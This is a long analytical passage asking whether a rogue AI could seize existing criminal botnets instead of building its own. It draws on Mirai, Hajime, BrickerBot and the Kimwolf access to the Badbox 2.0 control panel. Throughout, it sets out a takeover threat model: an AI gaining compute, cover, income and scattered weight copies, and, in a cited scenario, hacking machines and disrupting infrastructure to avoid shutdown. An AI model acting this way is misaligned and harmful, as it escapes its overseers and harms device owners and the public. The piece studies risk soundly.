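# Could a rogue AI take over existing criminal botnets instead of building its own?

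## Botnets, rogue AI and what a takeover is

A botnet is a network of infected devices controlled by someone other than their owners. Each device is a bot, and the person or group in control is the operator. Most bots are ordinary devices such as home computers, routers, web cameras, video recorders and cheap TV streaming boxes. Operators make money from them by knocking websites offline, faking ad views, stealing passwords, or selling strangers access to the internet through the owners' home connections. Criminals have run botnets for more than twenty years, and for much of that time rival criminals, intelligence services, university researchers and the police have been taking botnets away from them.

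A rogue AI is an AI that pursues its own ends outside the control of any person or organisation. It would need computers to run on, and writers on AI risk have often supposed that it would break into them. Criminals already control millions of other people's computers through networks called botnets. An AI that took over a botnet might avoid much of the work of building its own. How much work it would avoid, and whether the botnet would be worth taking over, depend on how botnets work and how earlier takeovers went.

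### How bots get their orders

Building a botnet starts with infecting devices, usually through a security flaw, a guessable password or a trick on the owner, though some devices leave the factory already infected. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes a botnet of television boxes that Google and its partners dismantled in late October 2026. Google says the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong Technology, built and ran the botnet. The security journalist Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that the same malware turned up in karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices. Owners seldom notice an infection because the device keeps working.

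Next the malware contacts a command server, a computer from which bots fetch their orders. The bot normally starts the connection, because home routers block most unsolicited incoming connections. The server replies with an instruction, such as sending traffic to a target or installing another program. The bot carries it out and checks in again later. Operators use a control panel, usually a web page, that shows how many bots are online and sends a single order to all of them. Stolen data can travel back over the same connection. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026), a half-yearly count by an organisation that tracks the infrastructure of online crime, describes command servers as tools both for controlling infected machines and for extracting personal data from them.

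A botnet of a million devices may depend on a handful of servers and the web addresses that lead to them. Capturing those servers may give someone control of all the bots, while switching them off leaves the bots unable to reach their operator. A takedown, meaning an operation by police, companies or both to stop a botnet from working, usually targets these servers and addresses. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes a takedown in March 2026, in which American investigators seized the internet domains and virtual servers behind four botnets while Canadian and German police targeted the people who ran them. Defenders can also redirect bots to a server of their own, called a sinkhole, to count them and cut them off from their operator.

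Operators have two main protections against all this. One is to do without the central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass orders to one another, so the police have no single machine to seize. Sality, which American and European authorities disrupted on 31 August 2026, was a peer-to-peer botnet, but The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that investigators still managed to use sinkholing against it.

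The other protection is command signing, a cryptographic check that makes bots obey only orders from the holder of a secret key. The operator uses the key to sign each order. Every bot carries a matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't produce one, and ignores any order that fails the check. A thief who captures the server of such a botnet can watch the bots call in but can do little else without the secret key. For anyone hoping to capture a botnet, command signing may matter more than the number of bots.

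### What operators earn and how large botnets are

The most conspicuous criminal use of botnets is the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which thousands of bots flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. The four botnets in the March 2026 case (Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad) launched some attacks of about 30 terabits per second, a record, and some of the attackers demanded extortion payments from their victims. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* puts the number of attacks above 300,000. The operators sold access to other criminals, who chose some of the targets, in what the U.S. Justice Department calls a "cybercrime as a service" model.

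A less visible trade uses the bots' internet addresses. A residential proxy is a home device that relays a stranger's internet traffic, so the traffic seems to come from that home. Websites that would block visitors from a data centre tend to admit visitors from a household. Krebs reports that customers' uses for these addresses include account theft, advertising fraud and the mass copying of web content for AI projects. The XCPE boxes supplied this market. Videostrong sold criminal affiliates access to the boxes and loaded their programs onto them, so a single TV box could earn money for several parties at once. The programs faked advertising traffic, enrolled the boxes in proxy networks and installed more malware.

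It is hard to say how much money this brings in, since operators don't publish accounts. The proxy trade as a whole is certainly large. One proxy service whose software XCPE boxes routinely downloaded belongs to the Lithuanian company Oxylabs, which relaunched in October 2026 after an investment that reportedly valued it at $3.6 billion. That valuation covers the whole business, so it doesn't show how much infected boxes contributed.

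Each bot in a botnet can have very little to do. *Explaining botnet* (Rijo, 2026) describes Badbox 2.0, which used 10 million televisions to fake 5 billion advertising requests a week. Each television therefore made 500 requests a week, or about one every twenty minutes, which a very weak processor can manage. The operator profits from having many devices in many real homes and has no reason to care how powerful each one is.

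Botnets with millions of bots are no longer unusual. The four in the March 2026 case together held more than three million devices. XCPE had 1.3 million boxes, and Ben Brundage, the founder of a firm that tracks proxy networks, told Krebs that this figure was "highly conservative". Google expected its action against the affiliates' servers to cut off at least 10 million further devices that the affiliates had infected by other means. NetNut, a residential proxy network that the FBI and several companies disrupted in July 2026, had at least 2 million.

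Google calls it extremely challenging to estimate the size of a residential proxy network. One box can carry several firms' software, so adding the networks together would count some boxes more than once. Figures for the Sality botnet also vary widely. Investigators have linked 11 million internet addresses to it over the years. At its peak the operator could reach up to one million machines, according to The Brussels Times. By the time the authorities stopped it, the number was just over 15,000, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*. These figures could all be right, because home connections change address, so one machine can account for many addresses, and machines drop out as their owners clean or replace them. Somebody who captured Sality in 2026 would have gained only about one machine for every 700 addresses linked to it.

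The number of command servers can fall while the number of bots rises, so counting servers doesn't settle the matter either. Spamhaus found 14,952 command servers in the first half of 2026, down 30% from the previous six months. Most belonged to programs for controlling individual victims' machines or to security-testing tools that criminals have adopted. The twenty most common malware families had roughly 12,000 servers, of which about 850 belonged to Aisuru and Mirai, the two families that Spamhaus classes as DDoS botnets.

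### What a rogue AI would need

An AI is rogue if it pursues ends of its own and nobody can any longer redirect it or shut it down. An AI agent that breaks into computers for a criminal is still a tool, even if the criminal barely supervises it. An AI could go rogue because its developers misjudged what it had learned to aim at, because an adversary sabotaged it, or because a crowd of interacting agents produced behaviour that no one intended. Whatever the cause, the rogue AI considered here has lost or abandoned any computers its developers gave it and has to find others to run on.

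A rogue AI first needs compute, the processing power and memory used to run or train an AI model. Without it, the AI is just a stored file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone or something must copy those weights to a new machine before the model can run there. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but any other AI would need access to its own weights before it could run on a botnet or any other new source of compute.

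A rogue AI would also need network access and cover. If it worked from one fixed address, it would be easy to trace and block. A botnet could hide its traffic among that of the human attackers who already use botnets for cover. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026) reports that in one week of January 2026 Google saw more than 550 hacking groups, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, hide their activity behind a single residential proxy network, Ipidea.

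A rogue AI could also use money to rent computers, legitimately or fraudulently, buy stolen passwords, or pay people to do what software can't. Botnets make money, but much of it comes through customers, payment accounts and a reputation in the criminal market, and whoever takes over the bots doesn't automatically get any of these. Customers who buy proxy traffic, for example, may go elsewhere.

Finally, a rogue AI would benefit from storing copies of itself, ideally on machines with many different owners, so that no single raid could destroy them all. A copy that isn't running needs only storage, but the weights of the largest open-weight models take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than a camera or TV box can hold.

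So the same botnet can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. A network of television boxes offers excellent cover and some income, but almost no computing power. A network of gaming computers with powerful graphics processors, the chips most AI models run on, might be worth having even at a hundredth of the size.

### Where the question comes from

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described several ways an advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. In one scenario, a user tells the system to gather all the information it can about physics and leaves it running for several weeks. Acquiring information becomes a drive that overrides the system's safety training. More computing power would let it gather information faster, so it starts breaking into machines with graphics processors to run more copies of itself. The biggest data centres are too well guarded,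 but it gets enough processors for thousands of copies "either from smaller datacenters or from massive botnets". It later disrupts power grids and communications to keep people from shutting it down.

Steinhardt gave each of his scenarios a 3% to 20% chance that something like it was even possible, assuming a sufficiently capable system existed. He also had computer engineers look at the botnet idea. They thought that running a large AI model across scattered consumer machines would be very difficult and would use only about a thousandth of the hardware's capacity. Steinhardt came to think that smaller data centres were the more likely source of computing power.

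A March 2026 report discusses the idea at greater length. It covers "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that could run hacking campaigns for weeks or months without human help. It lists large botnets among the ways such an agent could obtain compute, but describes renting processors and stealing the passwords to cloud accounts as easier. Its example is a botnet of gaming computers, similar to those criminals have used to mine cryptocurrency. According to the report, mismatched hardware and slow, uneven connections would cause problems, and researchers have done only limited theoretical work on running AI this way.

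Both works picture an AI that infects the machines itself, and neither asks whether it might take over a botnet that a criminal had already built. Steinhardt cites real criminal botnets, many of which had passed a million computers and some ten million, but he uses them to estimate how many machines a very good hacker could gather. If taking over an existing botnet were easy, the skill and time needed to assemble a large one would be less of a barrier than they appear. The engineers' objection would still stand, because a stolen botnet runs on the same kind of scattered consumer machines as one the AI built itself.

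### Four ways to use someone else's infected machines

"Taking over a botnet" can mean several quite different things. A useful way to compare them is by what work each would save a newcomer, whether a rival gang or an AI.

In an eviction, malware removes rival malware from a device that both can infect. This saves the attacker little work, because it already needs its own malware, its own way into the device and its own command servers, which is all it takes to build a botnet from scratch. The attacker gains sole use of the device, which is useful when each program would use the whole processor or connection if it could. But the attacker has to take over devices one at a time, and a later rival can evict its malware in the same way.

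A takeover, in the strict sense, means gaining the power to give orders to bots that someone else infected, usually by getting into the operator's command server, control panel, or the account that manages them. This can save a rogue AI an enormous amount of work, because one successful break-in may bring a million devices that someone else spent years collecting. But the AI still has to break in and learn how an unfamiliar system works. Even then, the bots may reject its orders if they accept only commands signed with the operator's key. The evicted operator, who knows the network better than anyone, also has good reason to try to take it back, and the police may already be watching the botnet.

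An attacker who claims abandoned infrastructure doesn't have to break in or fight the current operator. Operators go to prison, lose interest or forget to renew a web address, but their bots keep contacting that address, and whoever registers it next receives the connections. This costs very little, but the attacker has to wait for an operator to neglect a botnet, and the remaining bots tend to be old and dwindling in number. Receiving their connections also doesn't guarantee control over them. If the bots accept only signed orders, the new owner of the address can count the machines but not command them, like a defender running a sinkhole.

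The last way is to rent, which means paying an operator or reseller for attacks, proxy traffic or the installation of a program on infected devices. Renting spares the customer nearly all the technical work, which is presumably why it is so common. The sellers of XCPE access and the operators in the March 2026 case all had customers. But the customer needs money and gets only what the seller chooses to sell, and the seller can monitor the customer, raise the price or cut the customer off. Losing one seller may not end the customer's access, however. Google has observed that when a takedown shrinks a proxy operator's own botnet, the operator starts buying capacity from competitors and reselling it, so the service can continue on different machines.

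Real cases don't always fit just one of these categories. KimWolf, for instance, grew by exploiting a weakness in residential proxy services that let it infect other devices on the proxies' home networks. It infected those devices itself, as someone building a botnet would, but reached them through proxy networks that other people had assembled.

### Judging a capture

Four questions make it possible to compare captures as different as a gang war over routers and a police raid.

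Someone who takes over a botnet may gain full command of the bots, the ability to run one program on them, a share of their traffic, or just a list of their addresses. Headlines usually give the size of the botnet, which is often the least informative measure of what the captor gained. The type of device matters as much as the number.

It matters how much each capture depended on skill and how much on luck, because AI systems may well become much more skilful than today's hackers but no luckier. If most captures took careful technical work, better AI should make them more frequent. If they happened because operators made security mistakes, they are limited by the number of careless operators. An AI that could search everywhere at once would find more of these mistakes than a person would, so skill can make up for some missing luck, but the AI would still depend on operators making mistakes.

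How long control must last depends on its purpose. An hour is enough for a large DDoS attack, which takes minutes, or for stealing passwords, which the thief keeps after losing the machines. An AI that relied on captured machines to keep running would need them for months, or would need to replace them as fast as it lost them. KimWolf infected millions of television boxes virtually overnight, according to Krebs, but split into much smaller pieces after researchers explained how it spread and dozens of proxy providers repaired their networks.

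A captured botnet might be useless to an AI that needs graphics processors, even if it would have given past captors everything they wanted, such as spam revenue, espionage or an end to the infection. For example, criminal affiliates paid for access to XCPE, which let them run their own programs on 1.3 million boxes. This took a business arrangement and no particular skill, and it lasted until Google and its partners shut the operation down. An AI in their place would have had somewhere to hide and a modest way to earn money from advertising fraud, but it would still have needed another computer to run on.

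## Mirai and the malware that removes its rivals

Criminals have been removing one another's malware since at least 2004, when three families of email worm, Netsky, Bagle and MyDoom, were spreading among Windows computers. The security company F-Secure found a version of Netsky that tried to remove Bagle from infected computers. The worms' writers also hid insults for each other in their code, as Silicon Republic reported in *It's war as worm writers trade secret insults in code*. The Register (2004) reported that nine new versions of Bagle, three of Netsky and one of MyDoom that Netsky did not disable appeared in less than a week. Later versions of Bagle stopped Netsky from running, according to *The Beagle Worm History & Lessons 2*, which calls Bagle "Beagle".

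In Network Computing's *Worm Authors Exchange Taunting Messages*, the security company Central Command described the feud as a battle for control of a huge army of compromised computers. But Netsky's author didn't win control of those computers. NZ Herald quoted an analyst at Sophos, another security company, who thought spammers were behind MyDoom and Bagle because many versions left a backdoor through which someone could later use the computer to send spam. He saw no profit motive behind Netsky. Removing Bagle from a computer took that computer away from Bagle's operator but didn't give Netsky's author control of the others Bagle had infected. Netsky had to reach each of those by email.

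By 2010, the ability to remove rival malware had become a selling point. Zeus and SpyEye were competing kits for building botnets that stole banking passwords. SpyEye came out in January 2010, and a later version could remove Zeus from a victim's machine, according to SonicWall. IT Business explained that the feature, called "Kill Zeus", gave SpyEye's user exclusive access to the victim's passwords. Without exclusive access, two gangs with the same password would be racing to empty the same account. eWeek's *SpyEye Bot Kit Takes on Zeus* describes the feature as a way to steal infected devices from the larger competitor.

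The rivalry ended in a merger. Krebs on Security reported that Zeus's author had given the source code to SpyEye's developer, who was to combine the two programs. The reported deal concerned the software, not the botnets that customers had already built with it.

Sole use of a machine matters even more to people who mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers. CERT-EU's *Hacking groups compete for cryptojacking cloud-based infrastructure* (2019) describes two such gangs, Pacha Group and Rocke Group, competing for cloud servers. Pacha's newer malware seemed largely designed to disable Rocke's miners, according to Intezer's *War on the Cloud*, and Rocke's malware carried a "kill list" of its own, according to TechRadar's *Cryptomining gangs go to war over unsecured Linux systems*. Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups* identifies this competition as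 a major reason the gangs keep improving their tools, although some gangs avoid it. A rogue AI looking for compute on such servers would probably find miners already there.

### How Mirai spread

The best-documented cases of malware removing its rivals involve Mirai, which infected hundreds of thousands of household devices in 2016. Two of its three creators ran a company that sold DDoS protection to Minecraft servers. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* explains that the company launched the attacks it offered to stop, and that it brought in the third creator to help build the botnet for them.

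Mirai spread through infected devices, called bots, that tried random internet addresses. When a bot found a device that offered a remote login, it tried usernames and passwords from a short list, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. If a combination worked, the bot reported the device and the login to a server, and a separate program then logged in and installed the malware. The newly infected device then began searching too.

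In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) reconstructed the botnet's growth from outside, mainly by monitoring a block of 4.7 million internet addresses for seven months. An accidental peculiarity distinguished Mirai's probes from other traffic. The researchers would have expected about 86 packets to show it by chance, but they recorded 116.2 billion, from 55.4 million addresses. As with Sality, addresses far outnumbered devices, so they instead counted the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. The count peaked at about 600,000, or one device for every 92 addresses seen over the whole period.

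The researchers also set up decoy devices to collect samples of the malware, used internet-wide scans to identify the kinds of machines infected, and drew on records from a program that posed as a bot and logged the operators' attack orders.

Mirai emerged on 1 August 2016. Within a minute 834 devices were scanning, and within 20 hours it had infected 64,500. The number settled between 200,000 and 300,000 in September and peaked at the end of November, after a variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had many of the affected routers, repaired them quickly. By the end of February 2017, only about 100,000 infected devices remained across all the variants.

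The researchers could identify the type or maker of the device in less than a third of the records, and most of those devices were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. More than half of the bots scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes a second. That is an underestimate, since bots may have stopped scanning to carry out orders, but it still suggests weak processors or slow connections. Together, though, the bots hit the Krebs on Security website with 623 gigabits of traffic a second.

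Mirai wasn't originally designed to remove its rivals. The researchers first saw it do so aggressively in a sample from 29 September, almost two months after the launch. From then on, Mirai stopped rival malware on a newly infected device and closed the remote login that Mirai itself had used to enter. That protected the device from other criminals who were trying the same passwords, but only until the device restarted. Mirai didn't survive a reboot, and the login came back open with the same password, so whoever reached the device first could take it over.

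### Many botnets from one program

On 30 September 2016 one of Mirai's creators published the source code, and within weeks many people were running Mirai botnets. In IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war*, Dale Drew, security chief of the network company Level 3, described a "turf war" over household devices. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. They estimated the groups' relative sizes from how often customers of a large American internet provider looked up the servers' names. By this measure, the original botnet was the largest until early October, and two newer ones had overtaken it by the middle of the month.

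Technical effort didn't decide who won. The group with the most lookups showed no sign of having developed its malware over time, while another, which kept adding passwords, came only 19th of the 33. The leader may have had better servers or started at the right moment, but this can't be determined from the study. The results are evidence against expecting a more skilful attacker, human or AI, to beat all its rivals, since extra skill may help little when almost anyone can break into the devices.

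The operators also attacked each other directly. Mirai DDoS attacks targeted 47 of 484 addresses used by Mirai command servers. Flooding a rival's server can temporarily stop it from sending commands, but it doesn't give the attacker control of the rival's bots.

So the people who displaced the original botnet never took control of it. Getting the program from Mirai's creators saved them most of the work of writing their own, but anyone could get it without displacing a rival.

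A program with a list of common passwords can collect 64,500 devices in a day, so taking over a botnet of such devices saves less work than its size suggests. A takeover should be worth most when the original operator needed something hard to get, such as a rare flaw or a deal with a manufacturer.

The published code remained in use long after its release. One botnet derived from it, Satori, peaked at almost 700,000 devices, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025).

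### Hajime and BrickerBot

Some people who broke into these devices said they were doing it to keep criminals out. Hajime, a worm that surfaced in October 2016, infected the same kinds of device as Mirai but contained no attack code. About every ten minutes it displayed a message from its author that began "Just a white hat, securing some systems". A white hat is a hacker with good intentions. Symantec's modest estimate of Hajime's size was tens of thousands of devices. According to TechTarget, Symantec researcher Waylon Grange gave the author some credit because Hajime blocked several services that other malware used to get in.

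Grange was less sure that the author deserved trust. Hajime installed a backdoor, and its operator could run commands on any infected machine at any time, as SecurityWeek reported. A camera with Hajime was safer from Mirai, but its owner depended on a stranger's good intentions. The whole network could have become an ordinary criminal botnet if its author had changed course or lost control of it. Hajime had some protection against a loss of control, because it was a peer-to-peer botnet and its author signed his messages cryptographically. A rival could infect a device that had just restarted before Hajime returned to it, but commanding the rest of Hajime's devices would have been a different problem.

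BrickerBot's author, who used the name Janit0r, was willing to break devices to keep them out of botnets. According to Silicon UK, Janit0r said that the malware first tried to secure a device without damaging it, and that "plan B" was to disable devices that probably couldn't be secured. BrickerBot did this by overwriting the device's storage with random data, which made the device permanently useless to botnets and to its owner.

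It is unclear how many devices BrickerBot destroyed. Pascu (2017), in *BrickerBot creator retires after bricking 10 million IoT devices*, reported that Janit0r claimed 200,000 by January 2017, more than 2 million by late April, and more than 10 million on retiring that December. The last figure would be over sixteen times the number of devices that Mirai held at its peak. The security company Radware detected 1,895 attempts to disable devices in four days, most of them from one version of BrickerBot (Bonderud, 2017). These detections confirm that the attacks happened but can't confirm the total.

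### Does an infection point to an easy target?

A newcomer who has to break into each device could still save a lot of searching by targeting devices that rivals have already infected. An existing infection shows that the device can be broken into and that its owner hasn't noticed.

The best evidence on this is in Griffioen's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022). In early 2018, weeks after Janit0r retired, Griffioen and a colleague ran 7,500 decoy devices in home, company and cloud networks. The decoys recorded 300 million login attempts from about 204,000 infected devices. The researchers could identify Mirai's variants by name from these attempts, and could calculate when an infection had begun because of a weakness in how Mirai produced random numbers. This let them track devices as they passed between 39 variants.

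The results seem at first to support the argument. Previously infected devices accounted for 88.5% of all new infections. On average, a device caught another infection within 33 hours of losing one.

Most of these devices, however, were reinfected by the same variant. About 175,000 had only one variant throughout the study, while 28,000, or roughly one in seven, switched to another variant at least once. The previous operator had an advantage over rivals because the bots had reported the working password to its server. When the same variant returned, it did so within an hour and a half on average. Griffioen suspected that operators noticed when a bot stopped checking in and reinfected it at once, but he couldn't prove this from outside.

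The 88.5% may also just reflect how common infection was among weak devices. By 2018 Mirai and its imitators had been searching the internet for well over a year, and probably few weak devices had escaped them all. If nearly every weak device has been infected at some point, knowing that a device was once infected adds little to knowing that a login succeeded.

Closing the way in mostly kept rivals out while an infection lasted. Only 8.9% of the infected devices had more than one variant at once, in part because Mirai's code sometimes left a second way in open. At least two variants appear to have fixed this, because Griffioen found no rivals on devices running them. Rivals generally had to wait for a reboot, but not for long. Infections on routers lasted 12 hours on average, and some of the malware seems to have crashed its own hosts. In one network, devices with a variant called Masuta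 restarted after an average of 32 minutes, while Hajime's infections there lasted nine times as long as the network's average.

Larger botnets tended to be faster at capturing devices that another variant had lost, because they had more bots scanning for them. An AI starting from nothing would be at a disadvantage. Even the large botnets lost bots about as fast as they gained them, some 27,000 a day each way across all the variants, and Griffioen concluded that they would have died out if the operators' own servers hadn't kept reinfecting devices. A rogue AI could hardly run only on such a botnet, because it would need reliable computers elsewhere to keep the botnet going.

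An infection can draw attention to a device that nobody was watching. Owners of cameras and routers usually don't monitor them and often couldn't repair an infected one. Censys points out that many flaws need an update from the manufacturer, which never comes for products it has stopped supporting. Internet providers, however, may intervene. Telefónica Colombia had more Mirai infections than any other network in September 2016, and by the following February 98.5% of them had gone, which Antonakakis and colleagues took as a possible sign that the company had acted. Researchers can also detect bots that scan the whole internet. On a company's servers, a cryptocurrency miner that uses too much processing power can slow the business down enough that technicians investigate.

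Newcomers don't need the hint, because weak devices are still easy to find. In July 2026, Censys counted more than 500,000 machines online that still ran a web server program discontinued in 2005. Since the police action in March 2026, more than 20 competing botnets have emerged from the remains of Kimwolf alone.

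## Kimwolf inside the Badbox 2.0 control panel

Gangs that remove one another's malware from routers and cameras have to take over each device separately. In January 2026, evidence suggested that the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, had an account on the control panel of Badbox 2.0, a botnet about five times the size. The account might have let them install Kimwolf on TV boxes that the Badbox 2.0 operators had already infected, without breaking into each one.

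### Badbox and Badbox 2.0

In 2023, researchers at HUMAN Security, a company that detects advertising fraud, identified the original Badbox, a backdoor in the firmware (factory-installed software) of cheap Android devices. HUMAN observed more than 74,000 infected devices, according to Zorz (2026), in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*. HUMAN explained that the backdoor let the operators install new programs without the owners' permission and so switch to a new kind of crime whenever an old one stopped paying.

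HUMAN's countermeasures cut traffic from the main advertising fraud to less than 1% of its peak, and in December 2024 the German government took down part of the botnet's infrastructure. By March 2025, HUMAN had found a much larger successor. HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* counts more than a million devices in it, including projectors and car entertainment systems. Four months later, Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the figure at over 10 million. Better counting may explain some of the difference.

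Google sued 25 unnamed people in China and asked the court to approve measures against the botnet's infrastructure, as Constantinescu (2025) reported in *Google Sues 25 in China Over Alleged BadBox 2.0 Botnet Operation*. The complaint described several groups, each handling a different part of the crime, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Many Badbox 2.0 devices came with the malware already installed. Others were infected by apps that the owner had to download during set-up, or by apps from unofficial app stores. An outsider would find it hard to install malware before devices are sold, because that requires access to the manufacturer or its suppliers.

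### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru, a botnet that had been infecting internet-connected Linux devices since August 2024. *Kimwolf v7*, a report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats the two as separate programs with the same operators, who turned to Android TV boxes around August 2025. In March 2026, Krebs on Security reported that Aisuru was used to seed Kimwolf in October 2025.

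Estimates of Kimwolf's size vary. CyberInsider cites an early figure of more than 1.8 million devices, and Krebs on Security gave more than two million in January 2026. American prosecutors later put it at over a million, in a statement that Alaska Native News printed. Some of its DDoS attacks affected US Department of Defense internet addresses, and the department's investigators took on the case.

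Kimwolf spread quickly because of a weakness in residential proxy services. Many services let customers reach other devices in the same home as the proxy device, which the router would normally shield from strangers. Kimwolf's operators used this access to find and infect TV boxes and digital photo frames that had no protection of their own.

Synthient, Ben Brundage's company, warned 11 proxy providers about the weakness and made it public on 2 January 2026. Most of the providers then stopped customers from reaching into home networks, which seemed to close Kimwolf's quickest route to new devices.

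### The seventh account

On 26 January 2026 Krebs on Security published part of a screenshot that appeared to show the Badbox 2.0 control panel. The panel listed seven authorised users, six of whom had addresses with the same Chinese email service. The image came from a former close associate of the Kimwolf operators, who said they took it while logged in to the panel. According to this source, the seventh account belonged to an operator known as "Dort", who had somehow added an email address to the list.

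The source said Dort would be able to load Kimwolf onto Badbox 2.0 boxes directly from the panel. Those orders wouldn't pass through a proxy provider, so the providers' repairs couldn't block them. Kimwolf's operators would no longer have to search home networks for vulnerable boxes, because the Badbox boxes were already checking in for instructions.

Using the account this way could have given Kimwolf's operators control of boxes even after they lost the account. Once a box was running Kimwolf, it would receive commands from Kimwolf's own servers, and deleting the account wouldn't remove the program. But the Badbox 2.0 operators could still have deleted Kimwolf through their own backdoor, which was on many boxes before the owner opened the packaging.

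Command signing might not have stopped an intruder either. If a panel signs orders automatically for every authorised user, anyone with an account can issue valid ones. It is unclear whether Badbox 2.0 used signing.

### How far to believe it

Krebs on Security was sceptical of the screenshot until it looked into the email addresses. Old website registrations and leaked account records connected two of the six other users to websites that HUMAN had already tied to Badbox 2.0. HUMAN had published its list ten months earlier, so a forger could have used it to find matching email addresses, but that would have taken considerable effort. The remaining four addresses led to people in China with no apparent connection to the companies behind those websites.

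These connections are good evidence that the panel was real, but much weaker evidence of what the seventh user could do. The published image shows a list of users and who was logged in, but not anyone installing a program, and control panels often give some users more power than others. The panel may also have covered only part of the botnet if, as Google alleged, several groups were behind Badbox 2.0. Some of the boxes may already have been running Kimwolf, since both botnets used the same kind of cheap Android device. The ten million devices in Google's lawsuit are therefore closer to an upper limit on what Kimwolf's operators could have gained than to an estimate.

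A screenshot also can't show whether Dort broke in. The source called the access unauthorised, and Krebs on Security described the account as apparently rogue. But Badbox 2.0's operators sold other criminals access to home networks, and the user list might look much the same if they had given a customer an account. In that case Kimwolf's operators would have been renting access, and the panel's owners could have cut them off at any time.

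The source said Badbox had escaped the proxy providers' repairs because it didn't sell proxies by itself. But HUMAN Security found that a group behind Badbox 2.0 sold access to the infected devices through a residential proxy service. The source may have meant only that the people who ran the panel left the selling to others. The panel would have bypassed the repairs in either case, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with a secondhand account of how the botnet worked.

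The source described only what Dort could do, and Kimwolf's later history suggests that its operators gained little from the access. Krebs reported that the proxy providers' repairs still helped to break up the botnet. That would be surprising if its operators had gained a lasting supply of millions of Badbox boxes.

The reporting probably ended the Kimwolf operators' access. Krebs on Security wrote to the Chinese email addresses in the screenshot, attached the image and asked about the seventh account, so any panel user who read the message learned which account to delete. The source suggested that Kimwolf's operators had held the access in reserve while the proxy route still worked, but it isn't clear exactly when they got it.

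### What happened to the botnets afterwards

Server takedowns disrupted Kimwolf twice in December 2025. On 3 February 2026, Unit 42 found a new version that gave bots more ways to find their command servers. Other criminals had meanwhile begun copying Kimwolf's method of spreading, so several botnets were competing for the same devices.

The operation of 19 March 2026 hit Kimwolf, Aisuru and two of these competitors. According to U.S. Justice Department figures reported by SecurityWeek, criminals had used Aisuru to issue more than 200,000 attack commands and Kimwolf to issue 25,000. The department thanked 20 companies and other organisations for their help, including Google, PayPal and Sony's games business.

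On the same day, Canadian police searched the Ottawa home of Jacob Butler, whom American prosecutors charged in April. Police arrested him on 20 May. The prosecutors allege that Butler is Dort and operated Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and one American count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The Krebs on Security report on the arrest covers Kimwolf but does not mention the Badbox 2.0 panel.

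Butler allegedly exploited another gang's poor security while neglecting his own. Investigators said they had connected him to running Kimwolf through internet addresses, account information, payment records and messages. According to Krebs on Security, the complaint shows that he did little to keep his criminal identity separate from his real one.

Court records indicate that Kimwolf came back after the March operation, according to CyberMaterial. Seizing a command server leaves vulnerable devices in people's homes, so the same operators or their competitors can infect them again.

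Badbox 2.0 lost much of its advertising income. HUMAN reported that its countermeasures made the fraud less profitable until the operators abandoned it, as they had with the original Badbox. But in January 2026 the FBI and Google were still looking for the people responsible, and in November HUMAN announced that it had disrupted Badbox 3.0. The operators of Badbox 3.0 reused parts of both earlier botnets, including a Badbox 2.0 proxy network that had reappeared under a new name and was advertised as having about 200,000 devices.

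At its peak, Badbox 3.0 produced roughly 40 billion advertising requests a day, compared with 5 billion a week for Badbox 2.0. Some of the requests were for ads that no device ever played (ThreatRoundup, 2026), so the 56-fold increase doesn't mean that it had 56 times as many boxes. HUMAN expects the operators to adapt again. It has linked the malware to a Chinese electronics manufacturer whose own software comes preinstalled on the boxes, so another server takedown may do little to stop new infected boxes from reaching shops.

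### What one account could be worth

Badbox 2.0 would have been far more valuable to capture than a botnet like Mirai, which a newcomer could rebuild with a list of common passwords. The Badbox 2.0 operators had collected more than ten million devices across 222 countries and territories, many of them through a supply chain that a newcomer couldn't easily enter. If the source was right, one extra email address on a list of users gave Kimwolf's operators shared control of those devices.

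How much this case should raise concern about a rogue AI depends on how Dort got the account, which nobody has explained. The most worrying possibility is that Dort exploited a flaw in the panel's software, because AI systems are getting better at finding flaws. If Dort used a password that one of the Badbox operators had reused, luck played a larger part. If someone inside the group added the account as a favour or for money, Dort's connections mattered more than any technical ability, and an AI with no history among criminals might not have been able to do the same.

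The Badbox 2.0 operators don't seem to have watched their control panel closely. It had only seven users, and one looked out of place even to an outsider. Evidently, criminals can run a very large botnet without keeping careful track of who has access, and other operators may be just as lax.

Dort's access became public because the Kimwolf operators bragged about it and a former associate passed the evidence to a journalist. An AI would have no obvious reason to brag. Some criminals may also have taken over botnets without telling anyone, so takeovers could be more common than the known cases suggest. Using ten million boxes would be harder to hide than gaining access to them. Companies such as HUMAN and Synthient monitor traffic from these networks, and they would have a good chance of noticing if millions of TV boxes suddenly started doing something new.

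## Russian state hackers on criminal botnets

If Dort had an account on the Badbox 2.0 panel, one criminal was using another's bots. Spies have also used criminals' bots, and their cases are better documented because security companies and governments examined the infected machines rather than just a screenshot. Three cases since 2022 involve Russian intelligence services, which could break into computers on their own but still chose to use machines that criminals had infected. They are probably the nearest human equivalent to a highly capable AI with the same choice.

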